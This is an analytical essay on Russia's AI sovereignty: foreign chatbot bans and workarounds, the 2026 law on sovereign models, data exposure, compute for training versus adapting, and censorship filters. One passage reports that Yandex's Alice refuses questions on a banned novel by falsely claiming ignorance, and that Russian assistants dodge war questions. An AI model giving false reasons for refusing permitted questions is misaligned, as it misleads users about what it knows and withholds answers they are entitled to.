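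MWS AI benefits if Russian customers worry about this, but the ban does exist. Russia was not among the countries OpenAI supported when it released ChatGPT. In its account of 2023, the AI newsletter Turing Post wrote that the site would not open from Russia without a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country, and that users could not register with Russian phone numbers. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* lists Claude and Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT as closed to Russian internet addresses.

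The cut-off that people warn about has largely happened, and millions of Russians seem to have got round it. In 2023 they could rent foreign phone numbers, buy virtual bank cards at very poor exchange rates, or use Telegram bots that passed their questions to ChatGPT. The bots were slower and had fewer features, and users didn't know who was collecting their data. In December 2024 MWS AI, then called MTS AI, estimated that fake versions of foreign models put more than 10 million people at risk (www1.ru, 2024). That estimate is likely to be high because it comes from a vendor, but the fraud is easy to carry out, since someone who has never used the real ChatGPT can't easily tell that a Telegram bot is running a much weaker model.

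OpenAI can also close individual accounts. CNews' *ChatGPT блокирует российские аккаунты* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI blocked Russia-linked accounts that it said had used ChatGPT to invent a community of experts and spread disinformation through it. OpenAI was responding to abuse, and the case doesn't show that it was looking for ordinary Russian users. But a company that has built its customer service on a foreign account has no good way to appeal if it loses that account.

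On 6 September 2026 ChatGPT stopped opening for some people in Russia. Complaints came from 27 regions, and The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) raised the possibility that Russia had started to block the service. Normally, OpenAI's server receives a Russian user's request, identifies the country from the address and sends back a refusal. This time the connection broke on the way to the server, and the Android app froze on its opening screen, according to androidinsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI's own restriction was not the cause, because its server can't refuse a request it never receives.

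The evidence that Russia blocked ChatGPT is incomplete. Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, had not confirmed a block by the next day, and BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that access returned after several hours. The disruption could have been a test or a fault. Мулько's *В России фиксируют проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT* (2026) noted that ChatGPT had large outages in several countries a few days earlier. However, a failure of OpenAI's own servers wouldn't normally break connections only on Russian networks.

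A VPN gets around either kind of obstacle, because OpenAI sees the VPN server's address and the Russian network can detect only encrypted traffic to that server. This stops working if the network blocks the VPN too, and T-invariant reports that blocks are becoming harder to get around.

The premise therefore holds for any model that a foreign company runs on its own servers, and it is a good reason for a Russian bank not to depend on ChatGPT. But it does not apply to an open-weight model the bank has already downloaded.

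### What Russian law restricts

Russia's own rules turned out milder than first proposed. In March 2026 the digital ministry proposed regulations that could have led to a ban on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*, a report by Ukraine's United24 Media based on Reuters. By June Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko was denying that the government was considering any bans. He wanted state bodies and critical infrastructure to use Russian models but said private companies could use any models they liked, according to Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026).

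The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law in July, completing all three readings in two days. The law creates two privileged categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". The government will decide where organisations may use only these models, as Interfax's *Правительство определит случаи обязательного применения только российских моделей ИИ* (2026) reported while the bill was still before parliament. Foreign systems already used in sensitive fields can stay until 2032 if all their data remains in Russia, according to Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026).

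CNews reported that, if the law received final approval, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2026 and the rest on 1 March 2027. There is no known confirmation that the president signed it. Even if he did, much of its effect depends on rules the government has yet to write. The law would hardly affect a chatbot developer such as Nanosemantics if the list of sensitive fields covered only power stations, but it would affect nearly all of the company's market if the list included banks.

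### Who receives the data

Any hosted chatbot sends the user's data to its supplier, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. If a lawyer in Kazan pastes a contract into ChatGPT, OpenAI receives it. Encryption protects the contract from eavesdroppers on the way, but OpenAI can still read it. If the lawyer reaches ChatGPT through a Telegram bot, the bot's owner can read it too.

Chinese services carry the same risk. In July 2026, amid reports of leaked user conversations, Roskomnadzor said it had not restricted DeepSeek, according to RT's *В РКН заявили, что не ограничивали доступ к DeepSeek* (2026). So concern about data does not seem to have led Russia to block this popular Chinese chatbot.

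Running the model on the customer's own computers removes this risk, and where the model was developed then matters much less. If a bank runs the Chinese model Qwen on its own servers, no data goes to Qwen's developer unless someone connects the model to software that sends it. The rule that lets some foreign systems stay until 2032 is based on the same distinction, since it allows foreign models for now but sets a condition on where the data is located.

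A Russian cloud service, by contrast, does collect users' data. This may be acceptable for a bank, which is subject to the same courts and regulators as the supplier, but it may be worse for an individual. T-invariant points out that chatbots keep conversation histories, usually under a registered profile, and that Russian law enforcement has access to the servers of companies such as Yandex and Sber. Someone who wants to ask what happened in Bucha may have more to fear from a Russian supplier than from an American one. The premise about data collection is true, but it supports running models locally and does little to show that Russia must train its own.

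### Running a model and training one

Russian developers can build their own models on foreign weights. Menon, for example, was developed in Novosibirsk from the Chinese model Qwen. Nobody in China can switch off a copy of the weights that is already on a Russian computer, and Menon's developers can train it further to change its Russian or how it answers.

They depend on China for the expensive original training that gave Qwen its general ability with language. If Qwen's developer stopped publishing weights, Menon would still work as well as before, but it would gradually fall behind newer models, and its developers would have to find another base or train one themselves.

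HSE University has also adapted an existing open model to Russian scientific terminology. The adapted version runs 2.7 times faster than the original and needs 73% less memory. At that rate, a model that needed 20 gigabytes would need about 5.4, which would fit on a much cheaper graphics card. The program has passed state registration, so a Russian registration certificate doesn't show that the underlying model was trained in Russia.

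Training from scratch takes vastly more computing than adapting. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a model uses 80 billion parameters at a time, as Yandex's newest one does, and its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens. That makes about 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. MSU-270, a supercomputer that Moscow State University launched in 2023, has a peak speed of 400 "AI petaflops", or 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If the developers had the whole machine and managed to use 40% of its peak, the training would take about 520 days. Adapting the finished model with another billion tokens of Russian text would take about 50 minutes.

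The token counts here are assumptions, and real projects lose time to failures and abandoned experiments, but no reasonable change to the numbers would close the gap. This is why a university or a small company can adapt a model, while training a large one from scratch takes a firm like Sber or Yandex.

Even those two need foreign chips. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI training, stopped selling to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to The Moscow Times. Turing Post listed the difficulty of buying such processors among the main obstacles to Russian AI in 2023, since they could not be ordered in bulk. It couldn't establish where the chips in MSU-270 came from. Moscow State University described them only as the "latest graphics accelerators", and Russia does not make its own.

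The end of processor sales to Russia hinders training models sooner than running them. A processor in a Moscow data centre keeps working after its maker leaves the country, so a bank can probably run today's model for years on the machines it already has. Training a new large model takes thousands of processors at once, and a developer who buys them through intermediaries pays more and can't be sure of the next shipment. GigaChat, which Sber trained from scratch, is more independent in its training than Menon, but it too would eventually run short of hardware.

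Whether Russia can build adequate models depends on what they are used for. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) argues that Russia is not competing at all, starting from the concentration of political power in a few hands. The Bell credits Russia for its search engine, self-driving technology and voice assistants, but found no Russian generative model that could compete with the latest ChatGPT. The headline of Igor Ashmanov's interview with Накануне.RU has him saying that Russia won't catch up with the United States and needs "asymmetric actions".

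These judgements are about the race for the best model, and they are consistent with the lag that Sber and Yandex admit. The premise still holds for routine work, where a lagging model is often good enough, but it fails where a customer needs the best reasoning available. A preference for domestic suppliers won't change that while the chip shortage lasts.

### Who decides what a chatbot says

In an August 2026 column for the magazine Profile, "A foreign picture of the world" (title translated), Igor Voroshilov argued on cultural grounds that Russia vitally needs its own "neurocode". Bylevskiy's *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens* treats the chatbot as a security problem for the Russian public.

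Some evidence suggests that models differ in this way. Skolkovo researchers studied the "cultural code" of language models, starting with Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. The language of the questions affected the answers, which weakens any conclusion about a model's culture drawn from such a questionnaire. The researchers then used a method they considered more precise and found statistically significant differences between YandexGPT and GigaChat on one side and American and Chinese models on the other.

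A statistically significant difference can still be small, and it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs change as a result. Russian ownership also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will reflect a Russian outlook. The views in those answers depend on the training text and the people who rate the answers, and neither may be Russian even if the company is. The web text that Sber used to train its small GigaChat was mostly English.

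T-invariant describes three main ways developers can control a model's answers. They can leave material on a subject out of the training text, but the model then has no information about it and may hallucinate. They can train the model further on answers that people have marked as good or bad, which makes unwanted answers less likely without ruling them out. Or they can add a separate program that filters the output and replaces forbidden answers with a refusal.

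Russian companies rely heavily on filters because the list of forbidden subjects changes quickly. A filter can be updated in little time, whereas retraining a model to remove its knowledge of a bestselling book would be very expensive. T-invariant's example is *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a novel that sold hundreds of thousands of copies before Russia's campaign against what the authorities call LGBT influence. Asked about it, Yandex's Alice typically declines to answer, saying it doesn't know enough. If the questions are indirect, it may begin a proper answer before the filter cuts it off. The stated reason is therefore false, and users can't tell from it what information the model contains.

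In 2024 officials criticized Yandex for this kind of caution. Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia would not discuss the killings in Bucha or the legal status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. He had also tried ChatGPT, which did answer. "I thought it would be harsh [Western] propaganda. But no," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

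This complicates the argument about foreign views. A senior Russian official looked for Western propaganda in ChatGPT, on the subject where it should have been easiest to find, and was surprised by its answers. This was one person's impression, and ChatGPT's answers may well be slanted on other subjects or in other versions, but the Russian assistants gave him nothing to compare with them. Igor Ashmanov, not Stanislav, demanded in the same dispute that a child should get one answer.

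If Alice had answered freely, Yandex would have risked prosecution over a sentence that nobody at the company wrote. When Alice refused to answer, officials accused Yandex of evasion. Training a better model would not have solved this, because Russian law and politics restrict what a company can publish, even through a model it trains and runs itself.

A company can also change a model's answers without training one from scratch. Menon's developers can adjust their model with further training, and a bank can add a filter that keeps Qwen off politics. The claim about foreign views, so far as it is true, mainly supports being able to make such adjustments. It supports training from scratch only if later training can't remove the original model's bias, and the Сколково study did not establish that it can't.

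The 2026 law ties control over a model's answers to the other kinds of sovereignty. According to a report at linux.org.ru, a model can count as sovereign or national only after someone has confirmed that it complies with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". A ministry that wants a domestic model only to keep its data safe would therefore have to accept a check on the model's values too. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) is suspicious of the concept and treats it as a way for authoritarian states to influence how the rest of the world governs AI.

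An early draft of the law would also have made developers liable for illegal output if they knew, or should have known, that their model could produce it, unless they could show they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. T-invariant expected Yandex and Sber to meet this requirement and smaller developers to struggle. The government later reworked the draft heavily, but if a similar rule remains, a small firm may find it safer to sell a bank a chatbot with scripted answers than a model that writes its own.
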